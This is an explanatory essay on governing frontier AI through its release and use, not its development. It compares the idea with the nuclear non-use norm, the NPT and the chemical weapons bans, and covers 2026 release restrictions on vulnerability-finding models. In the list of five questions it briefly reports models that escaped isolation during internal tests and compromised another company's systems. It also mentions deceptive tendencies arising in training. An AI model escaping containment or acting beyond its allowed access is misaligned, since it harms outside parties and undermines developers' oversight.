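# Governing the Use of Frontier AI Separately from Its Development

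## Stages at which AI can be governed

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, company policies and informal expectations that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. A government can restrict the building of a model, its spread to people who did not have it, its release to customers, or particular uses of it. The choice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, because a single one can write software, draft contracts and help a thief break into a bank's network. Governments could concentrate on release and use and leave development free. The world has mostly taken this approach to nuclear weapons among the states that have them. Those states still build and improve their arsenals, but none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

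In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the company's statement that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This capability is dual-use, meaning it can serve harmless or harmful ends, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds and attackers can exploit them.

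A government could regulate that ability at four points. It could forbid a company to train such a model, or to train it without permission. It could make the company guard the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with a copy run it. It could decide who gets access on release. Or it could regulate none of these and prosecute anyone who breaks into a computer, with this tool or any other. A ban on training would have blocked the harmless abilities along with the harmful one, because Mythos is, in Willison's description, a general-purpose model similar to the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

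In practice, most restrictions applied to release. Anthropic gave the preview only to selected partners, who were to find and fix flaws before attackers did. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Anthropic took two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". In November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces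 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held back its next model to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Anthropic also urged federal pauses in training, which would limit development.

This kind of delay allows time for repairs, which are slow. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity, now that models can find so many.

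### Stages and triggers

Development means designing, training and testing a model. Deployment, or release, means making it available to people outside the company that built it. Use is what a person, company or state then does with it. Proliferation is the spread of a technology to actors who did not have it. It can happen at any time after training, through theft, publication of the weights, or distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

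AI can also be governed when a developer uses its own model internally, a stage that is easy to overlook because customers never see it. A developer can do this whether or not it has released the model, so rules on release don't cover it. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer using a powerful unreleased model to make money on the financial markets. It also sorts AI laws by their trigger, the fact that brings somebody under the law.

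Use-based regulation applies when someone uses AI for a certain purpose, such as deciding on loans. Model-based regulation depends on a property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. Entity-based regulation depends on a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative clause that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They favour entity-based regulation and compare it with the regulation of banking, where products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can examine drugs one by one.

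The trigger for a law and the stage it regulates are separate choices. A law that applies to companies based on their spending can regulate what they do during training, before release, or in their own offices. Many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already crimes, so existing law already governs some uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that governing use can be enough for frontier models, mainly because some dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise in training, where the eventual user has no way to detect them.

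### When to act, and who enforces

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) arranges possible regimes in a nine-cell grid, according to when a regime mainly tries to limit a technology and who enforces it. Each cell contains a precedent or a proposal.

| | Below the state | States | Above the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Researchers set limits for their own field (the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA) | States cap a technology and enforce the cap at home (Biological Weapons Convention) | An agency inspects development (International Atomic Energy Agency) |
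| **Proliferation** | Norms on what to publish | States agree not to spread a technology (Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, export controls) | One international body holds a monopoly (the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, which failed) |
| **Deployment** | Professional standards and best practice | National standards (EU AI Act, commitments on first use of weapons of mass destruction) | An organisation regulates across borders (World Trade Organization) |

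The bottom row covers both release and use, so a promise about nuclear first use is in the same cell as a European product law. Most AI governance in 2024 fell in that row.

Forms of governance differ in how well they hold up when someone has a strong incentive to break them. At Asilomar in 1975, after a temporary moratorium, biologists agreed on safety measures for a new kind of genetic research, and the field largely kept to them. But disapproval from colleagues is a weak sanction against someone who stands to make a fortune or shift the balance of power. National standards have the force of law, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think they are well suited to deployment. If France protects its citizens' privacy and America does not, for example, the French lose little. Relying on national standards is dangerous for a military technology, however, because a country that holds back may fall behind.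 For that situation, they find the best historical precedent in what they call NPT+, which keeps a technology within a small group of states and adds norms on how those states use it.

One reason to limit AI early is that if a rule on training fails, controls on spread and use may still catch the problem. Early limits also apply to fewer actors. When Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote, the computing power for a frontier model cost on the order of $100 million, while running a model could cost a few cents per use, so many more actors could operate such a system than build one. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Training also depends on advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, which gives governments something physical to control. Acting early also helps politically, because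 a state or firm that does not know whether it will win a race has reason to accept limits on racing, and will want them less as it becomes more confident.

Limiting only the deployment of AI leaves research and harmless applications alone, so people who think AI is less dangerous relative to its benefits tend to prefer it. By the time AI is deployed, regulators also have a better idea of what they are trying to prevent. Development involves fewer actors but is harder to monitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this point about arms control, where a state that sees a rival deploy a forbidden weapon can often respond by deploying its own, but a state that discovers a secret development programme must start its own research and testing from behind.

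### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty of timing in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a line that Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints; once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this to people and institutions adjusting their behaviour around the technology, and to groups with an interest in keeping it obstructing attempts at control. AI poses a further problem because, by the time a regulator is ready, the technology may be in the hands of actors who are less willing to obey or whom the regulator cannot reach.

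Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that authors cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his proposals for dealing with it. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that tolerate error, and above all to make decisions that they could later correct. He also favoured many small units over a few huge, specialised ones. On that count, frontier AI looks poorly suited to his method because it has only a handful of developers and relies on enormous data centres.

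Releasing a model in stages fits the advice better. A company that gives a model to a few dozen partners learns how outsiders use it and can still take it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the company instead releases it as an open-weight model, by publishing its weights, anyone can download, run and alter it, and the company can no longer withdraw it.

### The nuclear comparison

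Much of the thinking about AI's stages borrows from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies are dual-use, grew out of scientific breakthroughs and matter to the rivalry between great powers. Often the main argument is the size of the possible harm, for which nuclear weapons seem the closest historical match. Policy drafts also use the comparison. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would sort models into hazard levels as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities.

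The 43 works apply the comparison to four areas. Some study the first years of the atomic age, when scientists tried to control a bomb that did not yet exist or had only just appeared. Others study strategy between rivals, or international institutions, often using the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. A newer group studies domestic safety rules and mostly uses nuclear power plants as the precedent.

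Hatz's main finding is that much of this work would still hold even if AI and nuclear technology turned out to be very different. Theories of deterrence supply a vocabulary. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts mutual assured destruction to states that could sabotage each other's AI projects. Failures serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American scheme of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, on one reading because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. The plan also shows that serious people once discussed handing a decisive technology to an international body, which makes similar ideas for AI easier to raise.

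This is probably slightly too favorable to the analogy. Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without analyzing a nuclear case or theory, and some of the strongest criticism appeared in magazines and newspapers. Her review also gives norms against use little space compared with inspections, treaties and the control of materials, even though the nuclear precedent for leaving development unrestricted among the great powers is a norm of this kind.

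In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses in every sector, whereas the most consequential use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Nuclear weapons also need plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can withhold. AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China. Horowitz and Kahn add that owning even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. They would rather govern AI through bodies that already oversee particular fields, such as aviation or medicines.

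The claim that AI is "not a weapon at all" is now harder to defend than the rest of the argument. In 2026 David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had in effect announced "a cyber weapon called Mythos", and AsiaOne reports that he granted there was some truth in it. But the general-purpose objection does not depend on that claim. It is a stronger objection to keeping AI within a club of states than to limiting its use, and the sector-by-sector approach that Horowitz and Kahn prefer is itself largely a way of governing use. The objection does make the nuclear norm difficult to copy, because that norm forbids one conspicuous act. A model answers millions of requests a day, so a norm on AI would have to pick out particular uses.

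Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a nuclear-style system could suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. Training a frontier model comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but running a copy of a finished model often does not.

### Five questions about any limit

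Whether a limit holds, on weapons or on AI, depends a good deal on the answers to five questions.

1. **Can others see a breach?** A missile test is hard to hide, and a training run is easier. Cyber weapons are worse still, because they work only while they stay secret, so a state that lets inspectors count them loses much of their value.

2. **How many actors could commit one?** A short list makes it easier to watch everyone and to work out who cheated. The list may be short for training and very long for use.

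3. **What would they gain?** States gave up some weapons that they did not much want. A rule against something that would enrich a firm or tip a war has to survive a stronger temptation.

4. **Can harm occur before any use?** A warhead in storage does little damage unless there is an accident. With AI the testing itself can hurt outsiders: OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that escaped their isolation during internal tests and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

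5. **Can anyone undo a breach?** A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and a government can order it to. Nobody can recall weights that strangers have already copied.

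## The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, though nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In the 1950s many American leaders expected them to be used again. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them".

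Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, gives the best-known explanation of why Radford was wrong. She attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo that developed after 1945, a shared belief that nobody may use them first. The taboo is stronger than an ordinary norm because any nuclear explosion in war would violate it, however small, and people expect the consequences to be terrible and unpredictable. It is unusual in that the nuclear powers own the weapons and rehearse using them, whereas Hindus who observe the taboo on beef do not keep beef in the house. The law does not fully back the taboo, because the World Court advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful but could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake.

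### How non-use became a norm

Few people held this belief in 1945. About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings, and the early protests came only from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. President Truman had more doubts than his reputation suggests. The day after Nagasaki he ordered a halt to atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the idea of killing another 100,000 people horrified him. In 1946 he put a civilian commission in charge of the bombs but kept the authority to use them with the president alone. In 1948 a United Nations commission placed atomic weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction, along with lethal chemical and biological weapons.

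The Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953, tried to make nuclear weapons ordinary again. Its small "tactical" weapons, designed for the battlefield, looked cheaper than large armies, and threats to use them would be more believable if people thought of them as normal. Under a policy paper of October 1953, the armed forces were to treat nuclear weapons as they would other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO adopted a plan to use them first against a Soviet conventional attack. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, campaigned in public against what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional arms. He was already using the word "taboo" in private only eight years after Hiroshima, when he told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons".

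Much of the resistance to nuclear weapons came from outside governments. In 1950 a petition to ban the bomb gathered 500 million signatures around the world. A communist-led peace council had started it, and it suited the Soviet Union, which was behind in nuclear weapons and wanted to discredit America's. After an American hydrogen-bomb test in 1954, a broader movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in animal bones and milk products, which made the tests a health problem for people far from any war. From the mid-1950s, American polls showed majorities against using nuclear weapons first. Western governments spied on peace groups, suppressed information about radiation and spread propaganda, some of which they knew to be false.

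By the end of the 1950s, the campaign to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary weapons had failed, and the men who ran it admitted this. Dulles said in 1957 that if the United States fought a local war with nuclear weapons, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had seen Germany. A year later Eisenhower told his advisers that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion. Neither man shared the taboo, and both regarded it as a nuisance, so the fact that they still behaved as if it bound them is good evidence that the taboo had force.

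Tannenwald finds this pattern in several crises. Eisenhower's administration considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. It considered them again in 1954, when Vietnamese forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu, and in the confrontations with China over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Each time, Eisenhower and Dulles counted hostile opinion at home and abroad among the obstacles. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike also set a precedent for the next. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy's advisers gave him a four-phase plan whose last phase was general nuclear war. After the Cuban missile crisis a year later, both superpowers tried harder to write their restraint into agreements.

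States without nuclear weapons also pushed for limits on their use. From 1961 newly independent and non-aligned countries had a majority in the UN General Assembly and used it to pass resolutions that called for a ban on using nuclear weapons and compared their use to a crime against humanity. The United States voted against such resolutions, but its arms control officials argued internally for concessions. In 1967 it accepted its first legal limit on its right to use nuclear weapons by joining a nuclear-free zone in Latin America that Mexico had proposed. In 1978 it and other nuclear powers promised not to use the weapons against non-nuclear states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

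By then some senior officials believed in the taboo themselves. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that after a nuclear strike America "would have worn the mark of Cain for generations". In 1972 Richard Nixon talked to Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but in Tannenwald's reading both knew they couldn't because other people believed in the taboo.

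Keeping a clear line against nuclear use meant giving up some uses that were harmless or less harmful. The US Atomic Energy Commission had hoped to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, and the government dropped the programme in 1974. It had doubts about cost and pollution, but Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, thought the decisive objection was that peaceful explosions would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In 1977 and 1978 a public outcry stopped the neutron bomb, a small warhead with less blast and more radiation. It was hardly crueller than existing warheads, but its opponents feared that it would be easier to use.

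Luck played a part as well. Tannenwald concedes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might never have developed. The weapons also spread slowly, at first because they were hard to build, which gave the taboo time to become established.

### Taboo, tradition or deterrence

A simpler explanation is deterrence, meaning that states hold back because the victim or its ally might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Deterrence must explain much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union once each could destroy the other. It explains less of the restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, such as the American war in Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973. The timing also fits poorly, because the taboo was already forming in the 1950s and the superpowers did not reach a nuclear stalemate until the 1960s.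 Deterrence could still explain the restraint in those wars if leaders feared the victim's nuclear-armed ally, or feared that a strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons later.

The political scientist Scott Sagan has defended a third account, which centers on fear of setting a precedent. He calls non-use a tradition that states keep because it serves them. A single violation could end such a tradition, whereas a taboo can survive being broken. Tannenwald replies that this account leaves out the moral side of the record. Leaders talked about a prohibition and felt bound by one, and Dulles himself noted that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, thought nuclear use wrong on religious grounds.

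The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Dulles and Eisenhower did not consider a tactical nuclear strike wicked, but they thought other people would, and that the United States would lose allies and damage its reputation as a result. They had this prudential reason for restraint only because millions of other people had moral objections. A norm of this kind can restrain a leader who does not believe in it, if those who do can see what he does and punish him for it.

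### Surveys and war games

Researchers cannot run experiments on presidents in wartime, so they have mostly tested the public. A taboo should hold even when breaking it becomes more useful, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) noted in describing an early version of the best-known study. In that study, *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda target and varied how much more effective a nuclear weapon would be than a conventional one. Willingness to use the nuclear weapon rose dramatically with its advantage. Those who opposed using it mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against America or its allies. Both results fit Sagan's view of non-use as a tradition better than Tannenwald's view of it as a taboo.

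In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino then put a modern version of Truman's choice to the American public. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015, according to Stanford News (2017). Respondents read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Almost half preferred a bomb that would kill 2 million civilians to the invasion, Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports, and 59% said they would approve if the president had ordered it. Approval was nearly the same, at just over 59%, for a strike that killed 100,000 civilians, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

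Some people would approve of a nuclear strike that they would not have chosen themselves. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, respondents ranked the 2-million-death option below the ground war, yet a solid majority would still have backed a president who chose it. Sagan and Valentino, quoted by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president in such a war. Their later work with Janina Dill, a scholar of the ethics of war, found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel.

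In the most detailed version so far, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues gave variants of the Iran story to 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024. America would win the ground war anyway, and in most versions a nuclear strike would end it with no further American deaths. Each respondent saw one of seven accounts of American losses, ranging from no figure to 40,000 soldiers, and one of two Iranian death tolls, 100,000 or 2 million.

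Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the story gave no figure for troop losses to 50% when it projected 40,000 troop deaths. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. When only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth of respondents still chose a nuclear strike. Slovic and colleagues also counted how many of eight punitive or related views each person held, on subjects such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who held none or one.

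The options offered also changed some answers. Later in the survey, everyone could choose between the ground war and either of the two strikes. Among people who had first seen only the 2-million-death strike, adding the smaller one raised total support for a nuclear strike. Slovic and colleagues think that 100,000 deaths look better beside 2 million than alone. Among people who had first seen the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%. This matters because a president also chooses from a list that someone else has drawn up.

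These figures are hard to reconcile with a strict taboo, since support rises with the number of soldiers at risk. Still, no version found majority support for the bomb. The larger strike also had less support in 2024 (about 36%, with 40,000 soldiers at risk) than in 2015 (nearly half, with 20,000 at risk). Opinion may not have changed, though, because the 2024 respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

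Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran one of the earlier surveys with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians did hold many Americans back. Schwartz (2024) asked whether people judge nuclear use by other countries more harshly than by their own. American officials had assumed so since at least 1950, when a government policy paper predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war that many West Europeans would think unjust. Schwartz's surveys in the United States and India varied only the country that used the weapon. Support was no lower when an ally or partner struck, according to an account on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, and it ranged from 37% to 54% for these foreign strikes. This weakens the idea, which had so worried Dulles, that allied publics hold a nuclear power back. But none of the targets in the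 surveys had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to think about retaliation.

Leaders may be more cautious than voters. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of Cold War war games in which members of the American elite played out crises. Players worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers. War games are not real crises, but unlike questionnaires, they give participants hours of argument with colleagues and an opponent who responds.

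Surveys can therefore show that an angry public would probably not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb, and might applaud him, but not that a president would want to use it. Respondents are usually told that the strike will work, and they answer alone, with no generals or allies to consult and no responsibility for the result. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios leave out real political stakes, and based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons in the 2016 campaign. Slovic and colleagues would add that leaders are human too, so the same distortions may affect them. If the norm holds, it probably depends more on officials, allies and procedures than on the general public.

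### A norm that people argue about

Most of this research treats the norm as either strong enough to prevent the use of nuclear weapons or not. Some scholars of international norms disagree with this approach. In their view, several norms usually apply to the same decision, and people argue about which should take priority. The result depends on who makes the case and whom they can persuade.

The difference between these explanations for non-use matters for precise, low-yield nuclear weapons, such as one that could destroy a bunker and kill few civilians. If the destructiveness of nuclear weapons has prevented nuclear war, less destructive ones make it more likely. If restraint depends on how seriously each side takes the other's threats, precise weapons may strengthen it by making those threats more believable. A taboo on all nuclear use would rule out precise weapons too, but if people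 mainly object to killing civilians, they may accept them. A leader could even present a nuclear strike as the humane choice, in which case a strong norm protecting civilians would help bring about nuclear use.

Dulles made this argument in 1957, when he wrote that new weapons could confine their damage largely to chosen targets. Supporters of the neutron bomb could have said much the same twenty years later. Both times an organised opposition movement had an answer ready and won, but it would not necessarily win again. A norm against some use of AI would face the same challenge, because a company or an army with a safer tool will say that the norm was never meant to cover tools like theirs.

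### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the NPT+ model

The norm against using nuclear weapons has always worked alongside other restraints, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty lets the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being, but requires them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, accept inspections and get help with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

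The world left a handful of states free to develop nuclear weapons, but it banned nearly all others from doing so and sent inspectors. Among the great powers, development was largely unrestricted. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

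Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise from this history in their NPT+ model, in which a few states hold the technology under norms for its use and the states that go without receive compensation. In the nuclear case, the compensation included reactors and fuel technology and, for many allies, a promise of military protection. For AI, they suggest that excluded states could use advanced models through a controlled online interface without holding the models themselves.

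Having few nuclear-armed states makes cheaters easier to catch, and it also helps sustain a norm against using the weapons in other ways. These states can reassure one another with fairly modest disclosures, such as their military doctrines, without opening their arsenals to inspection. They can also reach new understandings, as in 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. And if another country does get the bomb, the damage to the great powers is limited, because the tenth country to get it changes the balance of power much less than the first did.

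The nuclear model works best when extra capability stops bringing an advantage. Once the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough protected weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, another thousand warheads added little. They could then agree, in the START treaties, to limit the number they deployed. The NPT made this easier, because with more nuclear rivals each of them might have wanted a larger arsenal. If every extra warhead had brought an advantage, the two might have kept building more despite the norm against using them.

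Nobody knows whether AI will level off in this way. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one future in which developers learn to make a certain class of systems safe and gain little by building outside it. NPT+ might be enough in that case. In another future, a slightly more powerful system is always worth some extra danger. The same few developers would keep taking risks, and a norm on use would not stop them, because the danger would come from developing the systems. The second future looks more likely on the evidence of 2026, as leading companies themselves are asking for limits on the pace of development.

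The nuclear model also has drawbacks that a similar plan for AI would share. It divides states into haves and have-nots, and the have-nots resent it. Firms in the privileged states want to sell to the others, and great powers overlook violations by friendly states. The model lasted because the United States made it a central aim of foreign policy, on some accounts as important as rebuilding Europe, and backed it with threats as well as guarantees. AI would be harder still to govern this way if the chips that run an ordinary economy are also good enough for dangerous systems, since a country cannot easily give those chips up.

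### Where the norm stands in 2026

In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought". Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences they have never seen". MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, argues that such threats gradually weaken the taboo without breaking it, because they make nuclear use sound like a normal option. She was somewhat reassured that the United States did not raise its nuclear alert level and postponed a missile test that Russia might have found provocative.

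Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, so the norm against nuclear use has held in the narrow sense. But the norm still permits a state to use its arsenal to frighten others away from helping a country under attack. The war also strains the bargain behind the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries in Ukraine's position to want their own nuclear weapons as the old guarantees weaken.

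Formal limits on nuclear weapons are weaker than the norm against using them. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range arsenals, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Nearly all the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. China is adding warheads, and India is building forces that can launch from land, sea and air. Official pledges not to use nuclear weapons first have also weakened. Russia dropped the Soviet pledge in 1993, and India qualified its own in 2003 to allow a nuclear response to chemical or biological attack. According to MacDonald, only China has kept such a pledge consistently.

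Many states without nuclear weapons have instead sought to ban them outright. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt, took effect in January 2021. When MacDonald wrote, no country that owned nuclear weapons had signed it. As in the 1960s, the states with the least power over nuclear weapons are doing the most to stigmatise them.

### Answers to the five questions

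A nuclear explosion in a war is impossible to overlook, and with only nine nuclear-armed states, investigators could probably identify the one responsible. Developing nuclear weapons is much easier to hide, and South Africa built them without detection. This is one reason a rule against using nuclear weapons was easier to keep than a rule against building them would have been.

Only nine governments could use nuclear weapons, and in each of them few people have the authority to order it. The Kennedy administration also began fitting American weapons with electronic locks in the 1960s, which help presidents prevent unauthorised launches.

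How much a state could gain by using nuclear weapons varies widely. A first strike against another nuclear power would probably bring ruin. Against a country without the bomb, it might shorten a war, and the survey results are most worrying for this case. The temptation is also strong for a state that is losing a conventional war and sees a small battlefield nuclear weapon as a way to avoid defeat. Russia's 2000 doctrine, adopted when its conventional forces were weak, provided for nuclear use in response to a conventional attack.

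Nuclear weapons caused harm even before any use in war, through fallout from tests, and governments did limit this part of their development. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused testing in 1958 and banned atmospheric tests in 1963, the first time states had banned the testing of a weapon. The ban removed most of the harm to bystanders, but underground tests and the arms race continued. Since 2000, only North Korea has tested nuclear weapons. This may be the most useful part of the nuclear record for AI, because it shows that rivals accepted a limit on development when development was hurting people, even though they would not accept one for the sake of disarmament.

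It is unclear whether anyone could repair the norm against using nuclear weapons after a nuclear strike. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, thought in 2015 that another nuclear detonation might conceivably shock the world into disarmament, but only under very special conditions, such as a single small explosion, perhaps an accident, with no escalation. Nuclear retaliation might restore deterrence, but it would also confirm that nuclear weapons have a place in war. Governments that wanted to save the norm would have to respond with diplomacy, sanctions and conventional force, even though surveys suggest their own public would want a harsher response.

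## Chemical and biological weapons, from a ban on use to bans on possession

Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons spread disease or toxins that living things produce. In 1925 governments banned the use of both in war but left every country free to invent, make and store them. They banned possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons in 1993. Researchers can therefore compare a ban on use with a ban on possession for the same weapons, although the wars that tested these bans were very different.

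### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

An earlier rule, which outlawed gas only in projectiles, had failed in the First World War. At Ypres in 1915, German troops attacked with chlorine released from canisters, which was technically legal, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. By 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

After the First World War, few officials believed that anyone could control production. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces this debate through the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. In 1920 the League's military advisers thought that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question and that limits on peacetime production would not stop armies from using gas in war. Two years later, experts at a naval conference in Washington agreed, adding that industry needed growing amounts of several of the same gases. Lord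 Robert Cecil, a British politician, wanted the League to ask scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas, reasoning that nobody would gain much from a weapon that everyone understood. A League committee replied that it knew of no way to get them to do so.

The Protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade. In May 1925 the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. He conceded that someone would have to tell war gases from industrial ones, and that the ban would favour countries with a chemical industry over those without one. Nearly all the delegates thought a trade ban had little value unless states also gave up using gas. For the ban on use, they reused the wording of a treaty from the Washington conference, which never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. Poland insisted on adding a ban on germ warfare, and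 the delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June.

In the *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925), the parties agree to be bound "as between themselves", which made the agreement a contract. If one side broke it, the other could reply with the same weapons, and it did not protect colonies, insurgents or countries that had not joined. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other states stated these limits in formal reservations. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, concludes that the limits made the Protocol a no-first-use agreement. The Protocol had no inspections, and because it allowed retaliation, it gave every party a justification for keeping a stockpile.

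### The ban on use in wartime

All the main armies in Europe had gas during the Second World War, and none used it in battle on any scale. (Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps, but the rule against using gas covered only warfare.) Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would never use gas first and would retaliate in full if its enemies did. Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, which the Allies lacked, but Hitler's chemical experts told him that the Allies probably had it too.

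Gas was also not very useful. It suited trench warfare better than mobile warfare, and both sides were poorly prepared to fight in it. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany, and called it "absurd to consider morality on this topic". They advised against the attacks because they doubted gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate. The political scientist Richard Price gives more weight to the stigma, and argues that armies had neglected gas partly because decades of condemnation had set it apart from other weapons.

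The stigma may well have mattered, but events outside Europe suggest that the threat of retaliation mattered more. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, though both countries had joined the Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. Lamberth and Scharre also treat reciprocity as the main source of restraint in war. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. By contrast, the norm against using nuclear weapons has held even in wars against countries that could not retaliate.

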